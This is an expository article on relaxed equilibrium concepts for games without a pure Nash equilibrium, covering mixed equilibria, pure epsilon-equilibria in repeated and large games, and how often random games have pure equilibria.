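# Relaxed equilibrium concepts for games without a pure Nash equilibrium

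## Why some games have no pure Nash equilibrium

Game theory uses mathematics to study situations in which several parties make choices and the result for each depends on the choices of all. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists apply it to price competition and auctions, engineers to road and data traffic, and biologists to conflict between animals. However, many games have no Nash equilibrium if each player must choose one definite action, and some games with infinitely many actions have none even if players may choose their actions at random. Game theorists, economists and computer scientists have developed weaker definitions for these cases, each of which keeps only part of Nash's idea of stability.

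### Players, payoffs and regret

A game consists of a set of players, with a set of actions and a payoff function for each player. An action profile a lists one action per player, and uᵢ(a) is the payoff it gives to player i. We write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except i, so (x, a₋ᵢ) is the profile that results if i switches to action x and the others keep their actions.

A best response to a₋ᵢ is an action that earns i the highest payoff available against it. Player i's regret at a is the largest value, over all of i's actions x, of

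uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a),

which is the most that i could gain by a change of action alone. Regret is never negative, because staying put is one of the options. A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile at which every player's regret is zero. "Pure" means that nobody randomises.

### Matching pennies

Two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides match, Row wins Column's coin; if they differ, Column wins Row's. Each cell below gives Row's payoff first.

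| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, Column loses a coin at heads–heads but would win one by showing tails, so Column's regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. At heads–tails, Row loses and would do better with tails. At tails–tails, Column would do better with heads, and at tails–heads, so would Row, which leads back to heads–heads. One player has a regret of 2 at each of the four profiles, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

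### Shapley's game

In matching pennies, one player's win is the other's loss, but a game can also lack a pure equilibrium when the players' interests partly agree. One example is a game with three actions per player that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that a natural learning procedure can cycle forever.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
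| **Row: 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose Row and Column each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. Column earns 1 at (1,3), (2,1) and (3,2) and 0 otherwise. At (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), both earn 0, and either could earn 1 by switching numbers. At the other six profiles, the player who earns 0 could also earn 1 by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

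The profitable moves from (1,1) form a cycle. Column earns 0 at (1,1) and gains by moving to 3, which gives (1,3). Row now earns 0 and gains by moving to 3 as well. From (3,3) Column moves to 2, from (3,2) Row moves to 2, from (2,2) Column moves to 1, and from (2,1) Row moves to 1, which returns play to (1,1). One player has a regret of 1 at each of the six profiles in this cycle, and both players have a regret of 1 at each of the three empty profiles, so this game has no pure equilibrium either.

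### What randomising adds

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Players who use mixed strategies compare expected payoffs, so the payoffs must be numbers that capture each player's attitude to gambles, whereas a pure equilibrium requires only each player's ranking of the outcomes. A mixed Nash equilibrium is a profile of independent mixed strategies at which every player's expected regret is zero.

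*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) derives a test for mixed equilibria from the fact that a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. That average can equal the best available payoff only if every action with positive weight earns the best payoff. So in a mixed equilibrium, every action a player sometimes uses is a best response, and the player is indifferent among all of them.

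In matching pennies, if Column shows heads with probability q, Row expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Row will mix only if these payoffs are equal, which requires q = 1/2. By the same reasoning, Row must also play heads half the time in equilibrium.

In any equilibrium of Shapley's game, both players must use all three actions. Suppose Row never plays 1. Column's action 3 gives a positive payoff only against Row's 1, so Column does better with another action and drops 3. Row's action 3 gives a positive payoff only against Column's 3, so Row drops it too and plays only 2. Column's best response is then 1, but Row's best response to that is 1, which contradicts the assumption. Removing any other action of either player leads to the same contradiction. Since Row uses all three actions, each must give Row the same expected payoff. Row's expected payoff from action j equals the probability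 that Column plays j, so Column plays each action with probability 1/3. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Row does too. This is the only equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is 1/3.

### Nash's theorem

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one mixed equilibrium, so both games must have one. The proof reduces finding an equilibrium to finding a fixed point, which is a point that a mapping sends to itself.

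Nash mapped each profile s of mixed strategies to the set of all profiles in which every player plays a best response to s. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to the set it is mapped to. Nash showed that this map meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that such a profile exists. The space of mixed profiles is closed, bounded and convex. Each set of best responses is also convex, because any blend of two best responses is a best response. Finally, expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so if a sequence of profiles converges, any limit of best responses to those profiles is a best response to the limit profile.

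The 1951 paper replaced this with a more direct argument. Let gᵢ(x) be the gain player i would get by switching from the current mixture to the pure action x, or zero if there is no gain. The largest of these numbers is i's regret. Now change the probability sᵢ(x) of each action to

(sᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x)) / (1 + the sum of i's gains over all actions),

which shifts weight towards actions that would have done better. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some profile stays where it is. At that profile, look at the worst action that player i actually uses. It does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero, and its probability would shrink unless the denominator were exactly 1. Hence all the gains are zero, nobody has any regret, and the profile is an equilibrium.

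The fixed-point argument does not apply to pure actions. Luckraz (2026) points out in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* that a finite set of actions lacks the continuity and convexity that such theorems need. In matching pennies, for example, best responses send each of the four pure action profiles to the next in a cycle, so none of them is a fixed point. Randomising fills in the space between these profiles, and the equilibrium is at the middle of that space, where each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

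Nash also assumed that the players act independently, without collaboration or communication, so the probability of a profile is the product of the individual probabilities.

### Why one might want something else

Every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the most persistent complaint about these equilibria is that each player must be indifferent among the actions they mix, as the test above requires. In the unique equilibrium of matching pennies, Row would do exactly as well by always showing heads. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described the puzzle in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*: if a mixed strategy is rational, then so is every action in it, and so is any other lottery over those actions. Yet only one set of odds sustains the equilibrium, and the player who must use those odds has no reason to prefer them.

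In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff for heads–heads rises from 1 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, Row expects 4q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, where q is the probability that Column plays heads. These are equal when q = 1/3, so Column must now play heads a third of the time instead of half. Row still plays heads half the time, because that keeps Column indifferent.

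Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the usual reading of "strategy" as a plan of action does not fit the way theorists use the word, including in mixed strategies. According to Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote*, Rubinstein came across a game similar to matching pennies while reading Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter" on a flight to New York. In the story, a boy of about eight is widely admired for guessing well at "even and odd". Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in the lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, observe that children who play such games try to guess the opponent's choice or mislead the opponent rather than choose at random. People who do randomise on purpose, such as a tax authority picking files to audit, usually want to influence others and care about the odds they use.

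Defenders of mixed equilibrium have several replies. One is that individuals need not randomize, because the probabilities can represent shares of a large population in which a third of the members always play 1, a third always play 2, and so on. This interpretation suits some settings well, particularly in biology, but it still requires an explanation of what keeps the shares stable. Another treats the probabilities as the other players' beliefs about someone who in fact picks a single action. This yields only a weak prediction, that each player picks some best response to those beliefs.

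John Harsanyi (1973) gave the best-known defence of mixed equilibria in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*. Suppose each player in matching pennies has a slight private taste for heads or tails, equally likely either way, which the opponent cannot see. Each player then has a strict reason to follow that taste, but to an observer the choices look like fair coin tosses. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* extends the idea to players who fear that the opponent may find out their mixture, and shows that in almost all two-person games the well-behaved equilibria can be justified this way. This answers the objection that players have no strict reason to follow their mixtures, provided that such private differences exist. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that the result is robust when behaviour depends on details outside the model. If a manager's action depends on breakfast, for example,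 a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium.

The laboratory evidence is mixed too. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs of people repeatedly played one of two three-by-three games, each with a single equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Average play came close to the equilibrium probabilities, but play moved in strong cycles, whereas the theory describes independent draws.

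A second difficulty is finding the equilibrium. Nash's worked example was a three-player poker game with one-card hands, only high and low cards, and a single bet size. After eliminating most of the possible moves, he still had to solve simultaneous algebraic equations. In the solution, the first player opens on a high card with probability 0.308, a number whose exact form involves the square root of 321. Nash remarked that much more complex games might be solvable only by approximate methods. A third difficulty is that the theorem does not extend to every infinite game. If two players each name a whole number and the larger wins, there is no equilibrium even when the players can randomise.

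### Games that do have a pure equilibrium

Some families of finite games always have a pure Nash equilibrium. The best known are potential games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal identified in 1973 and Dov Monderer and Shapley developed in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is a single function P of the action profile that rises whenever a player gains by changing only their own action. In the strictest version, an exact potential, P rises by exactly the amount the player gains.

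Such a game with finitely many profiles must have a pure equilibrium. P takes its largest value at some profile, and no player can gain by deviating from it, because a gain would raise P above that value. So every regret there is zero. Players who take turns making any improvement they like must also eventually stop, because P goes up at every step and has only finitely many values.

For example, suppose three drivers each choose between two roads, and the delay on a road, in minutes, equals the number of cars on it. Let P be minus the sum of 1 + 2 + … + k over both roads, where k is the number of cars on a road. With all three cars on one road, P is −6. If one driver moves to the empty road, that driver's delay falls by 2 minutes, from 3 to 1, and P rises by 2, to −4. No driver can then shorten their delay by switching roads. P does not measure the drivers' welfare, because their combined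 delay fell by 4 minutes, from 9 to 5, while P rose by only 2.

Matching pennies has no exact potential. P would have to return to its starting value after a cycle through the game's four profiles, so the movers' gains would have to sum to zero, but they sum to 8. The game has no looser potential either, because every mover in the cycle gains, so P would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. The cycle in Shapley's game rules out a potential for the same reason.

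In supermodular games, actions are ordered from low to high, and higher choices by others make a higher choice more attractive to each player. For example, firms may invest more in compatible technology when other firms do. Suppose all players start at their lowest action and repeatedly switch to their highest best response. No one can move down in the first round, and because higher choices by others never lower a player's highest best response, no one moves down in later rounds either. With finitely many actions, the process must stop, and it stops at a pure equilibrium.

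These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. A game can contain a cycle of improvements and still have a pure equilibrium. In weakly acyclic games (Milchtaich, 2026, *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*), from every profile some sequence of improvements leads to a pure equilibrium, even though other sequences may cycle. All games of perfect information, such as chess, belong to this class. Games outside the special classes may or may not have a pure equilibrium. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) reports that about 63 per cent of large random games have one.

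### Which parts of the definition can give way

A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile a such that, for every player i and every action x open to i, uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ≤ 0. The easiest way to relax this condition is to replace the zero with a small positive number ε, so that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. When players minimize costs, the tolerance can instead be proportional to cost.

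Another approach counts actions instead of measuring the gains from switching. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) accepts a profile if each player i uses one of their kᵢ best actions against the others' actions, however much they could gain by switching. This requires only each player's ranking of outcomes, not the numerical payoffs that mixed strategies need.

A relaxed concept can also drop the requirement that players randomise independently. If a player's randomising reflects a private signal, as some defenders of mixed equilibrium hold, there is no obvious reason why different players' signals should be unrelated, and correlation allows outcomes that no independent mixtures can produce. Other concepts replace "every action x" with a smaller set of deviations, so that a profile has to withstand only small adjustments, or only deviations of a particular form.

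Finally, a solution can be a set of profiles instead of a single one. At each of the six profiles on the loop in Shapley's game, exactly one player can gain by switching actions, and only one switch gives that player a gain. That switch leads to the next profile on the loop. Players who start on the loop and switch one at a time, only when they gain, therefore never leave it.

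## Pure ε-equilibrium: tolerating a small gain from deviating

An action profile a is a pure ε-equilibrium if, for every player i and every action x open to i,

uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ≤ ε.

Every player's regret is then at most ε, and a profile that passes with one tolerance also passes with any larger one.

Every finite game has a pure ε-equilibrium for some ε, so what matters is how small ε can be. The smallest possible ε is the minimum, across all profiles, of the largest regret any player has. Pradelski and Tarbush point out that in matching pennies, no profile qualifies when ε is below 2, and all four qualify once ε reaches 2. In Shapley's game the same jump happens at ε = 1. Pure ε-equilibrium therefore doesn't help predict play in either game, since any choice of ε excludes either every profile or none.

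In rock–paper–scissors, suppose a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. After a tie, each player could have earned 1 instead of 0, a regret of 1. After any other outcome, the loser could have earned 1 instead of −1, a regret of 2. So if ε is at least 1 but below 2, the three ties are pure ε-equilibria and the other six outcomes are not.

### Why the units matter

Changing the units of a player's payoffs can create or destroy a pure ε-equilibrium, but it cannot affect a pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose we record Row's payoffs in matching pennies in tenths of a coin and leave Column's in whole coins. Row's regret when the coins differ becomes 20, while Column's regret when they match is still 2. With ε = 2, only the two matching profiles now qualify, although the players face the same game.

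The payoffs therefore need a scale on which a gain of ε means roughly the same thing to every player. Profits in a common currency often work. Theorists also rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which makes the threshold in matching pennies 1, the whole range. But this method is sensitive to outcomes that never happen. Suppose each player also has a third action that loses its user 999 coins and pays the other player nothing. Nobody would choose it, yet payoffs now run from −999 to 1, and the old regret of 2 shrinks to 0.002 of the range. A tolerance proportional to cost avoids this problem.

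### Cooperation in a long but finite game

One of the best-known uses of ε-equilibrium concerns collusion rather than existence. Roy Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied whether a cartel could hold together in an industry whose firms choose their output repeatedly over a fixed number of periods. Such a game already has a Nash equilibrium, in which the firms repeat the one-period equilibrium throughout. Radner found that if firms settle for nearly optimal responses, and the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms, a cartel can last for any given length of time. If there are many firms and the time is short, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

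The prisoner's dilemma is a simple illustration of the argument. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives them 3 each, mutual defection gives them 1 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. They play 100 rounds and care about their average payoff per round. In round 100, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to defection in all 100 rounds.

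If both players use a trigger strategy, each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every remaining round. The best deviation is to defect only in round 100, when no punishment can follow. This earns 5 instead of 3, an average gain of 0.02 per round over the 100 rounds. Defecting in round 99 gains 2 points at once but loses 2 in the last round, and any earlier defection loses more than it gains. The trigger strategies are therefore a pure 0.02-equilibrium, and each player averages 3 per round instead of 1. With T rounds the necessary tolerance is 2/T, which falls as the game gets longer.

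Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw a stronger property from a 1986 paper by Radner. The trigger strategy does nearly as well as possible even against someone who plans to defect early. If the other player will defect from round 61, the best reply is to defect from round 60, which earns 5 and then 1 in those two rounds, while the trigger strategy earns 3 and then 0. The shortfall is 3 points, or 0.03 per round, and it is never larger, whichever round the opponent chooses. Defecting 20 rounds too soon loses 40 points, so a player who is unsure when the other will defect has good reason to wait.

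Friedman and Oprea tested this in the laboratory. They paired students at random for 60-second periods in which each could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment and see the other's choice. Across four sets of payoffs, the median pair spent between 81 and 93 per cent of the period in mutual cooperation. When players made only one choice for the whole period, cooperation almost disappeared. When the period was divided into eight steps, the median was 75 per cent with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and zero with the two sets that had the highest payoffs for mutual defection.

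To explain this, Friedman and Oprea used ε-equilibria in which each player cooperates up to some cut-off time. The faster the partner can react, the less a player loses by waiting too long, so a smaller ε is enough to sustain cooperation. They derived a formula for the expected amount of cooperation, then ran new sessions with between 2 and 60 steps per period. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the steps got longer, close to the predicted rates. The fit supports the particular family of strategies they chose, since the same game has many other ε-equilibria, including one with no cooperation. Nash had predicted this pattern sixty years earlier, when he expected players in a 100-round dilemma to use something like the trigger strategy, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

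Averaging over the whole game hides when the gain arrives. Viewed from round 1, defecting in the last round gains only 0.02 per round, but in round 100 it gains 2 points for a player who would otherwise earn 3. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore measure each gain at the time of the deviation. By that standard, cooperation unravels again. With the payoffs above, defecting in the last round always gains at least 1 point, so for any ε below 1 the only pure solution is to defect in every round.

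Radner also considered an intermediate case, in which players average their payoffs over the remaining rounds. With ε = 0.1, both players can then cooperate through round 81 and defect afterwards, because defecting in round 81 gains 2 points, an average of 0.1 over the 20 rounds that remain. The punishment need not be permanent. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) analyses strategies in which players respond to a first defection with a limited period of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. This period must be long enough that the defector does not profit and short enough that the victim still wants to resume cooperating.

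### Many players with little influence

Having many players can reduce ε even in a game like matching pennies. Suppose 1,001 people play as Row and 1,001 as Column. Each person shows one side of a coin to everyone in the other group and earns the average payoff. If 501 people in each group show heads, nobody can gain more than 2/1,001 by turning their coin over. No exact pure equilibrium exists, because an odd number of people cannot split evenly and someone always has a reason to switch, but the smallest workable ε falls from 2 in the two-player game to about 0.002.

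Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, proved a general result of this kind. They define the Lipschitz constant δ of a game as the largest change in any player's payoff that a single opponent can cause by switching actions. If δ is at most ε/2n, where n is the number of players, finding a pure ε-equilibrium is almost trivial, because the others' actions have little effect on a player's payoffs. If all players switch at once from any starting profile to a best response to it, the combined moves of the others shift each player's payoffs by less than ε/2, so no player's new action falls short of the best one by more than ε.

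Their main theorem allows far more interaction. If each player has at most m actions, a pure ε-equilibrium exists whenever

δ ≤ ε / √(8n log(2mn)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 players and two actions each, this lets one opponent shift a payoff by about ε/258, compared with ε/2,000 under the simple bound. With a million players, the others acting together can shift a player's payoff by some 90 times ε, so the players do have a strategic problem to solve.

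The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium, which Nash's theorem provides, and draws one action for each player from it at random. Fix a player i and an action h, and consider i's payoff from h against the actions drawn for the others. Because no single opponent affects this payoff much, the probability that it differs from its average by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−ε²/(8nδ²)). Counting only the n − 1 opponents tightens this estimate slightly and puts the probability below 1/(mn) when δ meets the bound. There are at most mn pairs of a player and an action, so the probability that at least one payoff differs from its average by more than ε/2 is less than 1. Some draw therefore keeps every such payoff within ε/2 of its average.

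That draw is a pure ε-equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses has the highest average payoff. In the draw, the player's action may give up to ε/2 less than its average payoff, and an alternative may give up to ε/2 more than its own average, so switching gains at most ε.

The bound is close to the best possible. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a game on a square board of lights in which each row player can flip a whole row and wants it lit, while each column player can flip a whole column and wants it dark. For some starting patterns, more than a third of the columns stay badly unbalanced whatever the row players do. The players of those columns can secure the full payoff of 1, and because their gains are the row players' losses, some row player then does so badly that flipping would gain them more than 1/3. The Lipschitz constant of this game is of order 1/√n, so the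 theorem's bound can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor. If the number of actions can grow without limit as players join, no bound much better than the trivial one holds.

Conversely, they derived Nash's theorem from their own. Given any finite game, they replaced each player with a large crowd, as in the coin example, and took a pure ε-equilibrium of the crowd game. The share of each crowd that uses an action serves as that action's probability, and the limit of these probabilities as ε falls to zero is an exact mixed equilibrium. This makes precise the interpretation of mixed strategies as shares of a population.

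Ehud Kalai's *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (2001) had earlier proved a stronger conclusion under different conditions. It considers games in which a player's payoff depends on the others only through the proportions who choose each action, and changes smoothly with those proportions. With many players, the actions drawn from any mixed equilibrium almost always form a pure ε-equilibrium, and the probability that they don't falls exponentially with the number of players. Even after seeing what everyone else did, no player could then gain more than ε by switching. Kalai's *Large Robust Games* (2004) showed that such equilibria also survive if players move in sequence, talk beforehand or revise their choices.

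The smoothness condition is essential. Suppose one expert chooses between two computers and everyone else wants to match the expert. In one equilibrium the others toss coins, and about half of them regret their choice, however many there are. Azrieli and Shmaya do not require payoffs to depend only on proportions, so their theorem covers networks in which each person responds to particular neighbours, if everyone has enough neighbours. When payoffs do depend only on how many people choose each action, they can relax the bound to δ ≤ ε/2m, which does not shrink as the game grows. Under this weaker bound, a random draw from a mixed equilibrium may not be an ε-equilibrium, even though some pure ε-equilibrium exists.

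These profiles can be hard to find even when they are known to exist. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) notes that Lipschitz games, unlike potential games, offer no obvious natural way to find one. Sampling from a mixed equilibrium requires finding the mixed equilibrium first. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) proves that, for some ranges of δ and ε, the search is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding a mixed Nash equilibrium, so a fast general method is unlikely.

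Pure ε-equilibria can also exist in large markets. Dixon (1987), in *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry*, studied firms that sell the same product and set their own prices, with each extra unit costing more to make than the last. No exact pure equilibrium exists. The only candidate is the competitive price, at which supply equals demand, but there each firm would gain by charging slightly more, because it would lose a few sales that earned almost nothing and make more on the rest. In a larger industry, a firm that raises its price loses customers faster, so it gains less. So for any positive ε, an ε-equilibrium exists once the industry is big enough, and if ε is small, all such equilibria have prices close to the competitive one. The existence result depends on how the cheaper firms ration their output, because if they serve some customers in full and turn the rest away,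 the gain from raising the price does not shrink.

### A dilemma with small stakes

A small ε does not guarantee that an outcome is near any Nash equilibrium. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that two people play once, with these payoffs:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.01 |
| **Row: defect** | 1.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and defecting gains a player 0.01 whatever the other does, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 0.01. At ε = 0.01, all four pure profiles are ε-equilibria, including mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player gets 1.01 and the other gets nothing. At any smaller ε, only mutual defection qualifies. The same pattern holds if 0.01 is replaced with a millionth throughout, because each player's payoff depends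 almost entirely on the other's choice.

The obvious objection is that a player has no reason to give up the extra 0.01, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Pradelski and Tarbush mention status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with what they already have. This bias could keep two players cooperating once they had started, but it would keep two defectors defecting just as strongly, and players who meet only once have no status quo.

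Dixon interprets ε as the fixed cost of making a decision and changing a price. If a shop would earn £5 more from a new price but must spend £10 on working it out and relabelling the shelves, its best choice is to leave the price alone. An ε-equilibrium is then an exact equilibrium of a fuller game that includes those costs. This is a good defence where such costs exist, and an economist could try to measure ε. It does little for the dilemma above, where the players have two actions and no earlier choice to revise, and can find the answer in a moment.

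Mailath and colleagues start from the analyst's ignorance instead of the players'. A model's payoffs are estimates, and any pure ε-equilibrium is an exact Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the model's by no more than ε/2. In the small dilemma, raising the payoffs for mutual cooperation to 1.005 and lowering the lone defector's to 1.005 makes cooperation an exact equilibrium. Someone who can measure payoffs only to within 0.005 therefore cannot rule it out, or, by the same reasoning, any of the other three outcomes. Measurement error justifies treating cooperation as possible, but not expecting it.

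People often leave small gains alone. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous sessions, switching from cooperation to defection nearly always earned less than one cent, and most players waited until the last few seconds to defect, if they defected at all. A few defected earlier, including one who repeatedly switched to defection and back before the partner could react, earning a fraction of a penny each time, until the partner defected too. But players in these sessions also had retaliation to fear, which is absent from the one-shot dilemma.

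Taking every small gain can also hurt the taker. Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, describe a game in which one agent can either take a modest reward or hand control to a second agent. The second agent can collect a steadily shrinking reward for as long as it likes before passing a large prize back to the first. If it always wants one more reward, it never passes the prize back. The first agent foresees this and takes the modest reward, so the second gets nothing. Both would do better if the second agent ignored negligible gains and the first knew this in advance. But in the one-shot dilemma, where the players choose at the same time, passing up the 0.01 benefits only the other player.

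## How often random games have a pure ε-equilibrium

To study how common games without a pure equilibrium are, theorists fix the number of players and actions, draw every payoff independently from the same distribution, and calculate what share of the resulting games have a pure equilibrium. They usually choose a continuous distribution so that payoffs never tie. Exact formulas soon become unwieldy, so most results describe what happens as the number of players or actions grows.

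*Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) traces research on pure equilibria in random games to the 1950s. In 1968 Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found that the share of random two-player games with a pure Nash equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as the number of actions grows. Dresher extended this to any fixed number of players in 1970. The limit is the same when the number of players grows instead, according to *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025).

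### Why the average game has one pure equilibrium

Player i, who has mᵢ actions, has no regret at an action profile a exactly when a gives i the highest of the mᵢ payoffs available against the others' actions. Those payoffs all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the probability that i has no regret is 1/mᵢ. The players' payoffs are independent, so the probability that nobody has any regret is 1/(m₁m₂…mₙ). The game has m₁m₂…mₙ profiles, so the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is 1, whatever the size of the game.

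The case of two players with two actions each is small enough to check by hand. Each player prefers one action against each of the opponent's two actions, which makes 16 equally likely patterns of preference. Two of these are matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. Twelve have one pure equilibrium and two have two, so the 16 patterns contain 16 pure equilibria in total. A random game of this size therefore has a pure equilibrium 87.5 per cent of the time.

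In larger games, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This distribution describes how many of a large number of rare, nearly independent events occur, and the probability of exactly k events is 1/(e·k!). A large random game therefore has no pure equilibrium with probability 0.368, one with probability 0.368, two with probability 0.184, and three or more with probability 0.080.

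The events "this profile is an equilibrium" are nearly independent because profiles rarely share any relevant payoffs. Whether a profile a is an equilibrium depends, for each player i, only on i's payoffs when the others play a₋ᵢ. If two profiles differ in the actions of at least two players, every player faces different opposing actions, so the two events depend on separate payoffs. The events are dependent only when the profiles differ in a single player's action. Two such profiles can't both be equilibria, because that player strictly prefers one of them. With ten players and two actions each, a profile has only ten such neighbours among the other 1,023 profiles.

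The Chen–Stein method bounds the error of a Poisson approximation when events are nearly independent. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, put a 1975 result by Chen into an easy-to-use form with two sums. The first takes every pair of events that may depend on each other, including each event paired with itself, and adds up the products of their probabilities. The second takes the same pairs, without the self-pairs, and adds up the probabilities that both events happen. No probability can differ from its Poisson value by more than the total of the two sums. For pure Nash equilibria the second sum is zero. For ten players with two actions each, the first is 1,024 × 11 × (1/1,024)², or about 0.011, so between 62 and 65 per cent of these games have a pure equilibrium. With 20 players the error is at most 0.00002. *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein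 Method* (1990) applies the method to other problems, including shared birthdays and runs of heads in coin tosses.

### What a small tolerance changes

Pradelski and Tarbush (first posted in 2025, revised in October 2026) proved that any positive tolerance removes the 37 per cent of failures in the limit. For any fixed ε above 0, any continuous payoff distribution and any cap on the number of actions per player, the probability that a random game has a pure ε-equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

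Suppose that each player has two actions, that payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that ε = 0.1. The probability that a player can gain more than 0.1 by switching actions is 0.9²/2 = 0.405, so each player is content with probability 0.595, compared with 0.5 when ε = 0. All n players are content at a given profile with probability 0.595ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ profiles, the expected number of pure 0.1-equilibria is (2 × 0.595)ⁿ = 1.19ⁿ.

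| Players | Action profiles | Expected pure Nash equilibria | Expected pure 0.1-equilibria | Share of games with no pure 0.1-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 5.7 | at most 18% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 | 32 | at most 3.1% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 1 | 185 | at most 0.6% |

The last column requires a further step, because a few games with very many equilibria could produce a high average even if most games had none. In this example, neighbouring profiles are less likely to qualify together than independent ones would be, so the variance of the count is at most its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, the probability that a game has no pure ε-equilibrium is then at most one divided by the mean.

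The expected number of pure ε-equilibria grows faster when players have more actions. With m actions per player, the growth factor is 1 + mε − εᵐ, which is 1.299 for three actions at ε = 0.1. But the theorem describes a limit, and the number of players needed to get close to it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. With two actions per player, an expected count of 100 requires 27 players at ε = 0.1 and 234 at ε = 0.01. With 30 players and ε = 0.01, the expected count is only 1.8.

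The theorem also gives players no way to find these profiles. In the 30-player game, about one profile in 5.8 million is a 0.1-equilibrium.

### The Master Theorem

Pradelski and Tarbush derive this theorem and their other results from their Master Theorem, a general statement about marking the points of a grid at random. In a game, the grid consists of the action profiles, and a profile gets a mark if it is a pure ε-equilibrium. Every profile must be equally likely to get a mark. Marks on groups of profiles must be independent whenever the groups are far enough apart, where distance is the number of players whose actions differ. Finally, to keep marks from clustering too strongly, there must be a limit θ on the expected number of other marks near a marked profile.

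If the expected number of marks converges to a constant c and the effect of nearby profiles vanishes, the count tends to a Poisson distribution with mean c, and the probability of no marks tends to 1/eᶜ. For pure Nash equilibria, c = 1. If the expected number instead grows without limit, and faster than θ, the probability of at least one mark tends to 1. Under slightly stronger conditions, the count also becomes approximately normal.

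The Poisson part follows from the Chen–Stein method, which bounds the error by μ(bp + θ), where μ is the expected number of marks, b is the number of profiles within the range of dependence, and p is the probability that a given profile has a mark. As the game grows, p shrinks exponentially, while in the basic model b grows only in proportion to the number of players, so the error tends to zero when μ stays at 1. The existence part needs only Chebyshev's inequality, as in the example above. The theorem also covers satisficing equilibria, because the marks can stand for other properties.

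### When players' interests align or conflict

When payoffs are independent, one player's payoff at a profile gives no information about another's. To relax this assumption, Pradelski and Tarbush give each player a private value for each profile, uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. A player's payoff is this value plus λ times the players' average private value. The players have a shared interest in some profiles when λ is positive and are in conflict when it is negative. At λ = −1, the payoffs at every profile sum to zero.

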